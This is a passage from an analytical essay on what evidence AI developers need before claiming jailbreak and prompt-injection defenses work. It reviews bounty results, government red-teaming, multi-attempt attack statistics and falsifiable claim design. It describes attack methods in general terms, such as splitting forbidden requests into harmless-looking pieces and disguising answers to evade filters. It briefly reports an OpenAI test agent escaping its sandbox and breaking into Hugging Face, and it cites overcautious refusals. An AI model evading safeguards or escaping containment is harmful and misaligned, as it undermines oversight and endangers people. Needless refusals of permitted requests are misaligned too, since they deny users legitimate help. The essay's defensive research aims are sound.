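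Derya and Sunar also attacked their own defense with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attempt succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since making the model less inclined to refuse also makes the pattern look abnormal.

The rebuilt defense held, but the test was narrow. The defense's builders ran both attacks themselves, on one fairly small model, and the attacks belonged to the same family as the one that had inspired the defense. The defense did worse than JBShield on some older methods, including PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording a request in fluent English until it works. The new detector caught 58% of 50 PAIR inputs, compared with 77% for JBShield. An attacker who had never heard of the defense might therefore do better than 7%, although an input that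 escapes detection does not always get a harmful answer.

### Safeguards in commercial products

The strongest counterevidence comes from companies that protect products with several layers and pay outsiders to attack them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detail. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had Claude generate many example conversations from it. It used these conversations to train two filters, one for users' messages and one for the model's answers.

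Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then made a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate per attempt from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. These results are good, but the attempts were a fixed set, and the 3,000 hours of human effort had been spent attacking a different version.

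In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated suspicious accounts. Still, a motivated crowd took less than a week to break a system that had looked very strong.

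*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing uncovered two general weaknesses. Attackers could break a forbidden request into pieces that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer. Both methods worked partly because one filter examined questions and another examined answers. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads the whole exchange, and later added a first check on the model's internal activations that takes little compute. The table compares the versions. A serious flaw here means a single method that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

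| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws | Methods that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty program; outside it, experts found some |
| Final version, with activation check | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The final version withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks. It refused only 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to computing costs. This answers the common objection that strong filters make a product too expensive or annoying to use.

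The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the original filters' rate, testers would have found about four serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. With such small numbers, luck could account for much of the improvement. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on a strict definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that works on a majority of the questions, and the one flaw the testers found seems to meet that definition.

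Tests of the two-stage version gave different results depending on who attacked it. Participants in the bounty program never found a method that worked on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, announced in February 2026 that its own automated attack had got past the strongest deployed safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers.

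Jailbreaks of this sort can also make a model less capable, so a person who gets past the filters may receive poor instructions. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, its score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's capability less.

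### Results on recent models

UK AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested, but it also reports that some safeguards now take more time and skill to break. Xander Davies of the institute remarks in a talk called *State of Jailbreaks* that the public evidence can seem contradictory. Breaking a model looks very easy on social media and hard in some company papers, partly because people count different things as a jailbreak. A social media post may show one bad answer, while a company may count only a method that works across a whole subject.

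Prompt injection succeeds more often when an attacker can make repeated attempts. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, not 63%, so some targets must be much harder to break than others.

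Attack success also depends on the setting. According to figures from Anthropic reported by VentureBeat, all 200 injection attempts against the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without extra safeguards, and 57.1% with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, ranks that model as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, had called the problem unsolved in June.

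Recent models show a similar mixture of progress and failure. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure is for the model alone, without the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds. In earlier joint work, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its filters.

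The research institute AI4I (2026) ran automated attacks on two Claude models across many kinds of harmful request. The most effective attack worked on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% of requests to Fable 5. These rates are far below those Nasr and colleagues reached, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. AI4I used general attack methods, so a tailored attack might succeed more often. Its requests also covered many subjects, while Fable's extra safeguards concentrate on high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

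Fable 5 was also the subject of a dispute about when a defense counts as broken. Government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone to comply. The order gave no details, but Anthropic believed it concerned a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor software flaws, all of them already known, that other public models could also find. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product. It suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and said that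 someone would probably find a universal one in time.

That same month a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it published a list of what the model's cybersecurity filters are and are not designed to block, and a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

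## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

The dispute over Fable 5 mixed two questions that courts keep separate. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, in this case whether Anthropic had to show that its safeguards worked or the government had to show that they didn't. The standard of proof determines how strong that evidence must be.

### Burden and standard in court

Suppose a store accuses a former cashier of stealing money and sues her to get it back. The store has the burden of proof, so if neither side produces any evidence, she wins. The standard of proof is fairly low, because the store only has to show that she more likely took the money than not. If the state prosecutes her for the same theft, the state has the burden, and the standard rises to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The same evidence could be enough to win the lawsuit but not to convict her. In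 a 1970 case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that it would be unfair to imprison someone on evidence only strong enough to win a civil suit.

In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote that a standard of proof divides the risk of a wrong decision between the two sides. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, they share that risk about equally. In this case, Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. He stood to lose his freedom, a far greater harm than the state would suffer from a mistake, so the Court held that "more likely than not" was too weak a standard.

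The Court also refused to demand proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, and people in desperate need of care would then go without. The Court chose a standard in between. Its reasoning suggests that the standard of proof for AI safeguards should rise with the harm that wrongly accepting one would cause, but that a developer whose safeguard works should still be able to meet it.

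The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that the burden should fall on AI developers. It objects to a view common among people who test models, that a company may release a model as long as outside testers find nothing wrong with it. Those testers may lack the methods to detect many dangers, and they tend to have less money, expertise and access to the model than the company does. The argument about access is especially strong for safeguards, because a developer knows what data it used to train its filters and which attacks got past them during development, while an outsider has to discover this by attacking. The essay also relies on the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, which is more disputed and has little bearing on a filter for an email assistant.

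### Drugs, aircraft and ciphers

In the United States, a drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works before selling it. The main evidence is a controlled trial, which compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. A useless drug sometimes shows an advantage by luck. With the usual statistical threshold, about 250 of every 10,000 useless drugs would pass one trial. The FDA traditionally wanted two trials, which reduces the number to about 6 (0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0006). These figures come from *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026).

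Prasad and Makary, then two of the FDA's top officials, announced that one trial would now normally be enough if other evidence supported it, such as a well-understood biological mechanism. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed the policy. The FDA then issued draft guidance in June. The guidance warns that the usual threshold may be too weak for a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

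Suppose a company runs one trial on each of 1,000 useless drugs, and about 25 pass by luck. If the company also tests 500 drugs that work, the useless ones make up a small share of those that pass, but if it tests only 10 that work, most of the drugs that pass are useless. The record of defenses against adversarial attacks is closer to the second case.

A second drug trial reassures the FDA because a useless drug would have to get lucky again to pass it. But ten static tests that draw on the same old attacks can all miss the same flaw in an AI defense, so passing ten may mean little more than passing one. Prasad and Makary make a similar point about drugs, that even four badly designed trials can mislead. A plausible mechanism also reassures the FDA, but it is weaker evidence for an AI defense, as defensive distillation showed.

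Test flights cannot confirm that an airliner meets its safety target. For failures that would bring one down, regulators usually look for a rate below about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need 114,000 years to fly that long. Manufacturers therefore have to argue from the design, backup systems, and records of how they built and checked each part. According to a report quoted in *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), software security has moved in the same direction over 30 years. Companies began by attacking finished programs, then inspected code and designs, and now follow standards for the whole development process. The report predicts that AI will follow, but that there will still be no meter for how secure an AI system is. The comparison with aircraft is limited because attacks on AI systems, unlike turbulence, can be designed to defeat a particular defense.

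Cryptographers face opponents who adapt. Nasr and colleagues write that in cryptography, a defense counts as robust only if the strongest human attackers, with plenty of computing power, cannot reliably get past it. Cryptographers therefore distrust a new cipher, a method for scrambling messages, until outsiders have spent years attacking it. When NIST wanted a new standard cipher in 1997, it invited designs from anyone, published them in full and asked the public to try to break them. Many of the best attackers were rival entrants. NIST accepted 15 designs, narrowed them to five, and in 2000 picked the one that became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

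Experts can attack a scheme for years and still miss a fatal flaw. In 2022, researchers broke two candidates in a later NIST competition for cryptographic methods that would withstand quantum computers. Rainbow, a digital signature scheme from 2005, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, was based on an idea from 2011. NIST selected it for further study in July 2022, and within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

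NIST had not yet made either scheme a standard, so the failures did little damage. AI developers rarely have that much time to find flaws, since they replace their models within months. If schemes that survived more than a decade of public study could fail this suddenly, a few weeks of private testing is weak evidence for a broad claim about an AI safeguard.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has worked out a general rule for when a passed test counts as evidence. As Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, states it, data support a claim only to the extent that the claim passed a test which would probably have exposed its falsity. She calls this the severity requirement, and it has two conditions:

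- The result agrees with the claim.
- If the claim were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

An inspector who checks a hundred bottles for cracks in a dark room will find none, even if some are cracked. The result agrees with the claim that the bottles are sound, but the second condition fails, so nobody has learned anything about the bottles. For a simple pass-or-fail test, severity comes down to detection power, the probability that the test finds a flaw if there is one, which is zero in the dark room.

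Many of the original tests of AI defenses were weak. For example, the fixed AgentDojo attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. The flaw in the test of defensive distillation is harder to spot, because its attack worked well on ordinary networks and became ineffective only against the defense it was supposed to test.

Mayo adds that a sincere effort to find flaws isn't enough. The severity of a test depends on what it could have found, and a careful, honest person can run a test that would have found very little. Many builders were sincere, and most who built the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

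Evidence can strongly favor a claim over a weak rival while barely testing the claim itself. Suppose one person believes that 90% of swans are white, and another that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second belief but hardly tests the first, because a person might also see one if only 30% of swans were white. Papers on AI defenses often contain a similar comparison. The builders report that an attack succeeded on 30% of attempts without their defense and 1% with it. This is good evidence that the defense does something, but it may stop that attack and few others.

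Not all statisticians accept Mayo's requirement. She argues against a school that judges evidence only by how probable the results would be under each competing hypothesis. On either view, we learn nothing from a test of an AI defense if a flawed defense would pass it as easily as a sound one. The disagreement matters more when researchers choose which results to report. If a builder tries twenty tests and reports only the best result, Mayo would count the selection against the claim, because even a poor defense would probably do well on one of the twenty.

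### The argument from the record

The case for a demanding standard can now be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Most of the defenses that adaptive attackers have tested failed.
2. A new defense resembles those defenses in the ways that matter.
3. Its authors' tests resemble the tests that missed the earlier flaws.
4. Wrongly accepting the defense would be costly.

So whoever claims that the defense works must supply evidence of a kind that would have exposed the earlier failures.

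Published studies probably overstate how often defenses fail, because attackers can choose weak targets and failed attacks usually don't make publishable papers. Results from the broadest sample of image defenses, tested with AutoAttack, do look milder than those from the studies in which every defense failed. But Athalye and colleagues tested every defense of the relevant kind that one conference had accepted, and seven of the nine failed at least partly. Nasr and colleagues also point to similar failures in related areas, including methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge or keep its training data private.

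The true failure rate is therefore unknown, which makes it harder to say how often a new defense will fail. But the argument doesn't depend on that rate. Each broken defense had first passed its authors' tests, and dozens of such cases show that those tests could miss a complete failure, regardless of how the attackers chose their targets.

Whether a new defense resembles the old ones is harder to settle. Academic prototypes usually consist of one technique and get little maintenance, while a large company can combine several layers, watch for attacks and repair what breaks. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo, now thinks this difference is important, as he explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He believed the problem was unsolvable for most of his decade in the field, but has concluded that defenders can have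 the advantage in one area, preventing a language model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over a long exchange. Such an attack must keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, whereas an attack on an image classifier needs just one wrong label.

FAR.AI, the research organization that Gleave leads, had just tested four companies' models with about 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques, most of them public. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the model gave detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions about one kind of harm. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each costing under $300 in usage fees.

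These results only partly support Gleave's view. FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, so its test sets a minimum, and the episode's notes suggest that a determined expert could break even the best safeguards in weeks. The two models that did badly also come from well-funded companies, which shows that funding alone doesn't make a safeguard strong. Both were much harder to break on biology than on chemical or nuclear weapons, which Gleave attributes to companies having worked on biology first.

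Layering defenses doesn't prove that a system is safe either. Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several guardrails, and Gleave warns that layers that read the same internal activations tend to fail together. A developer may well be right that its safeguard is different, but it should have to show this, for example with evidence that its layers fail on different attacks. Some designs are different in kind, such as removing an agent's ability to send email, and past cases of fooled models provide little evidence about them.

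A reader can usually tell how closely a defense's tests resemble the old ones by looking at what the builders did. If they ran only a fixed set of attacks, the resemblance is close. Calling an attack adaptive does not remove the resemblance, as the thirteen image defenses showed, and neither does using a purely automated search. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human contestants on a set of scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it does not show that a typical person does better than the program. But builders can test their own work well, as Madry and colleagues did with adversarial training.

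The harm from wrongly accepting a defense depends on what the defense is used for. If a pupil tricks a school's chatbot tutor into writing an essay, the harm is small, so the argument for a strict standard is weak. The argument is much stronger for a filter meant to keep weapons instructions from the public. False confidence can also do harm by itself. Someone who trusts a filter against prompt injection may give an AI agent access to a mailbox they would otherwise have kept closed, and could end up less safe than with no filter.

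### Is the standard too strict?

No defense for language models is known to withstand an attacker with unlimited time and money. A standard that required this would reject every defense, so it could not separate good safeguards from bad ones. Chief Justice Burger worried about an impossible standard of proof in Addington v. Texas. Cryptographers avoid the problem by defining security against every possible attack that stays within a stated amount of computation.

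Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense is not secure in the cryptographers' sense if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. A developer that accepts this could still make useful claims, for example that breaking its safeguard takes an expert at least two weeks, and that it normally notices and blocks such a person within two days. Testers could disprove either claim, so if they tried hard and failed, that would be some evidence for it.

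Strict reviewing may also drive people away from defense work. An opinion post, *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, complains that an attack paper needs to break only one model, while reviewers of a defense that stops 95% of attacks ask about the other 5%. Its author has met several researchers who gave up on defenses for this reason. This evidence is anecdotal, but the incentive is plausible. The post also argues that a defense which stops 60% of known attacks, and explains its failures on the rest, is worth more than one that claims 95% on a narrow test.

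This is a good reason to apply the standard to the claim and not to the defense itself. A static test can support the claim that a filter stops 60% of known attacks, but its builders need stronger evidence if they claim it will stop attackers who know about it. The post's complaint is then about reviewers, who would have to accept papers with modest claims.

Overly cautious safeguards also do harm. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, and the system treated this as a sensitive biology question and passed it to a weaker model. A more serious case came after an OpenAI test agent escaped its restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cognitive Revolution reports that OpenAI had to investigate with an openly downloadable model because the closed ones refused to help analyze the attack. An allegation that a product is dangerous should therefore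 not be enough on its own to stop its release.

In court, the duty to persuade normally stays with one side throughout a trial, but the duty to produce evidence on a particular point can shift to the other side. Under the same rule for AI, a developer would first have to present a severe test of its safeguard. A critic who wanted the product withdrawn would then have to produce either a working attack or a good reason to think the developer's test would have missed one. Carlini and Wagner, for example, could have cast doubt on distillation's test by pointing to the vanishing gradients before they had a successful attack. In the Fable 5 case, the government's order gave no details, so outsiders could not judge whether the government had met even this lighter duty.

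### Why higher stakes call for stronger evidence

In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Lewis Ross gives the example of a walker who passes a red-and-white mushroom. She might reasonably believe on slight evidence that it is safe. If she plans to eat it, she should want much better evidence, because a mistake could kill her.

A short calculation gives the same result for safeguards. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a safeguard does not work as claimed. Let B be the benefit of relying on it if it works and H the harm of relying on it if it doesn't, both compared with not relying on it. Relying on it is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means

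p < B / (B + H)

If the harm equals the benefit, the chance of error, p, must be below 50%, much like the standard in a civil lawsuit. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, p must be below 1%. Developers can rarely put exact numbers on the harm and benefit, but the permitted chance of error shrinks as the harm grows.

The record of broken defenses raises p for any new defense, whether it guards homework or weapons instructions, so the builders need more evidence to bring p down. High stakes lower the limit that p has to meet. A filter against weapons instructions faces both a higher p and a lower limit, while a homework tutor mainly faces the higher p. Ross discusses a similar case, the jurist Cesare Beccaria's argument that because the worst crimes are rare, a court should start out more doubtful that someone has committed one. Ross compares this to a teacher who hears that the laziest student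 has aced an exam. The teacher may take some convincing, but should not grade that student's paper more harshly than the others.

Criminal courts, by contrast, apply the same standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, to petty theft and war crimes. Ross thinks they should demand more proof when the punishment is harsher, but not less because a guilty person might offend again. He argues that a conviction is a call for the community to blame someone, and the danger of letting other people go free does not make that blame more deserved. This argument doesn't apply to safeguards, because a company that relies on one isn't blaming anybody. The calculation should therefore include what is lost by not releasing a model. If a model could help hospitals repair dangerous flaws in their software, B is larger and somewhat weaker evidence could justify releasing it. But where a failure could kill thousands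 of people, even a large B justifies only a small chance of failure.

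## Writing a safeguard claim that an attack could refute

Nobody can estimate the chance that a safeguard fails to work as claimed until its developer defines "works." The claim "Our model is robust to prompt injection" is too vague, because if an attacker gets through, the developer can reply that the attack was unrealistic, that it hit an old version, or that a model can fail once in a thousand tries and still be robust. A promise of complete protection would be clear, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to Fortune (2025). A useful claim therefore has to allow some failures and say how many.

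Headlines tend to omit the numbers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded across 129 test scenarios for browser agents.

### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads and answers email, and advertises it as robust to prompt injection. A version of that claim that could fail might look like this:

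| Part of the claim | What the company commits itself to |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 as sold on March 1, with its incoming-mail filter, its specially trained model and its outgoing-mail filter all running |
| Attacker's goal | To make the assistant send a private message from the user's mailbox to an outside address |
| Attacker's knowledge | How every layer works, but not the model's weights |
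| Attacker's access | Can email the user, and can practice on an account of his own |
| Attacker's budget | Two weeks, $5,000 and 100 emails to each mailbox |
| What counts as success | A code that testers planted in the mailbox reaches an outside address |
| Who decides | An outside testing firm, using the mail server's records |
| Permitted failures | At most 5% of mailboxes, within the 100 emails |
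| Cost to users | The layers block at most 1% of ordinary requests |

If testers stay within that budget and extract the code from 30 of 100 mailboxes, the claim is false. The company cannot call the attack unrealistic, because it chose the limits itself. The claim also fails if the filters stop every attack but block 4% of ordinary requests.

A company could make such a claim almost impossible to refute by limiting the attacker to one email and ten dollars, so readers still have to check that the attacker it describes resembles the people who will attack the product.

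### What goes wrong when a part is missing

A model's name does not identify a version. OpenAI published test results under the name GPT-6 Sol in both September and October 2026. Companies also update models without telling anyone, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. A researcher who cannot reproduce an attack may then not know whether it never worked or the company has patched the model against it.

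The safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. Anthropic tested prompt injections against Claude for Chrome, a product that lets Claude operate a web browser. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. A claim about "Opus 4.5 in Chrome" could refer to any of these three configurations.

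The claim needs to define the attacker's goal just as carefully. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a safety failure, even though some developers never tried to prevent it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, warn that an overall score then mixes weak defenses with differences in developers' policies. They recommend testing each kind of harm separately.

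It is easy to tell whether an attack on the email assistant succeeded, because the code either arrives or doesn't, but jailbreaks are harder to judge. If a user types a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues use this example to show that "any input that leads to harmful content" is a poor definition of an attack. A better definition would require the model to add something the user did not already have. The safeguard claim should name who or what judges whether it did, since automated graders make mistakes.

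Without a limit on refusals, a model could pass every test by refusing everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a milder version of this problem in a real product. It reports how the safeguards handled biology requests in tests by SecureBio, an outside group. The safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for the older model. A developer should report both numbers, because whether the change is an improvement depends on how much the refused harmless requests matter.

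### Why this was easier for images

Researchers who worked on image classifiers could state nearly the whole claim in one sentence. One such claim is that a model correctly labels at least 44% of the CIFAR-10 test images, whatever an attacker does to them, as long as no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. That limit, written ε, defines the allowed attacks, and an attack works if the model's label is wrong.

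A limit like this makes sense because the correct label depends on the picture. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A small ε keeps the picture looking like a cat, so any other label is an error.

Rando and colleagues explain that this reasoning fails for jailbreaks. A model should not give out weapons instructions whatever the user types, so the attack doesn't have to resemble any original text. It can be a role-play, a very long document or gibberish. An attacker who can download the model may even retrain it. Nobody would have counted retraining as an attack on an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong labels.

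Researchers also cannot replace ε with a count of changed letters or words. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve the meaning. Schwinn and colleagues argue that the available distance measures also fail to capture the meaning of a model's answers, so people or other models have to judge them, and people disagree about what is harmful.

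### Realistic limits on the attacker

Developers can still limit an attacker's time, money and access. Schwinn and colleagues argue that limits can reflect what real attackers are able to do, and that they make a test informative, because an unlimited attacker can usually get past any defense. They would also include computing power and attack complexity among the limits.

Ordinary obstacles can stop real attackers. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed, and the volume of mail got the Google account suspended. An attack that needed 10,000 emails might work in a laboratory but fail against that mailbox.

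The main objection is that developers choose the attacker's limits and would prefer an attacker they can beat. Limits also go out of date, because an attack that takes an expert two weeks today may be one that a program can carry out in an afternoon next year. Attackers also share what they find, so one person with a large budget can supply a method to thousands of people without one. Even withstanding every attack within ε, the most successful limit in the field, was only a minimum requirement, because an attacker can also alter an image in other ways.

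Developers can answer much of this by reporting results for several attempt budgets. OpenAI does this in a jailbreak test whose automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n. A reader who thinks ten attempts is too few can look at the result for a larger number.

Limits on the attacker's knowledge are harder to justify, because a secret design stops protecting anyone as soon as one attacker works it out. Schwinn and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography against relying on such secrets.

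### One attempt and many

OpenAI's update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) put GPT-6 Sol's robustness to indirect prompt injection at 97.13%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which has an appendix on Sol, describes this measure as the defender's success rate "averaged per defender query". If each query is one attempt, 2.87% of attacks succeeded.

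An attacker can try again, though. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.0287, this gives about a 52% chance of at least one failure in 25 attempts and 95% in 100. A model described as "97% robust" could therefore be more likely than not to fail within 25 attempts.

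Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. The table shows four imaginary models that would all score 97.13%. Its figures are for an attacker who does not learn from failures.

| Where the model is weak | Success within 1 attempt | Within 25 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally (2.87% per attempt) | 2.87% | 52% | 95% |
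| Half the tasks (5.74% per attempt) | 2.87% | 39% | 50% |
| A tenth of the tasks (28.7% per attempt) | 2.87% | 10% | 10% |
| 2.87% of the tasks (every attempt works) | 2.87% | 2.87% | 2.87% |

For a fixed average success rate per attempt, differences between tasks can only lower the success rate over many attempts. Extra attempts add little on tasks where the attacker has probably succeeded already, and they keep failing on the others. Sending the same text again may also achieve little, and a company may block a suspicious sender before he finishes. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, because his tenth attempt is more likely to work than his first.

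In published tests, the formula has mostly predicted too many successful attacks. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections, in which attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. The formula predicts 38% within 15. The gap can be much larger for a weaker system. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, predicts 99% by the 25th.

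For GPT-6 Sol, the formula gives 35% after 15 attempts. If its weaknesses are as unevenly spread as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the true figure would be nearer 19%. This is a rough guess because the 97.13% comes from a different test and Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks from earlier contests, which provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts their methods to this model.

The choice of attacks matters as much as the arithmetic. OpenAI's prompt injection tests use GPT-Red, a model it trained to write attacks. It also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to them. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate in OpenAI's test fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The tests differ in several ways, but part of Astra's gain may be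 specific to GPT-Red.

A benchmark's name alone doesn't identify a test. OpenAI reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Schneier quotes 20.0% for the same number of attempts. OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks and the other had 1,130, according to TechFeed, which may explain the difference.

### Hard cases

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a poison, but the recipe doesn't work. Schwinn and colleagues place such answers in a gray area between refusal and harm. The jailbreak refutes a developer's claim that the model refuses these requests, but not the weaker claim that it gives no useful help, provided that an expert has checked the recipe. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work.

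The developer should still record that the refusal failed, because a different jailbreak might get a correct recipe. When OpenAI rates how severe a jailbreak is, it first checks whether the attack gets the model to do what the company's policies forbid, and then how much the attack has damaged the model's abilities.

The claim about the email assistant covers attackers with $5,000, so an attack that costs $10,000 does not refute it. How much the attack matters depends on whether the attacker can reuse it. Few users are worth attacking at $10,000 per mailbox, but if the same email works on 1,000 mailboxes, each one costs him $10. The company would do better to state separate budgets for developing an attack and for using it.

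An attack that works once in a thousand tries can still refute the claim. If it has that chance in every mailbox, an attacker who sends 100 independent emails to each will break into 9.5% of them, which is above the 5% limit. If it always works on one mailbox in a thousand and never on the rest, he will break into 0.1%, and the claim stands. Testers can tell these cases apart only by attacking the same mailboxes repeatedly.

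An attacker who will rob anyone doesn't need to know which case is true. He can email each of 100,000 users once and expect about 100 victims either way. A company with that many users should also state how many victims one attacker could reach before it stops him.

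## Choosing the attackers and checking that they really tested the defense

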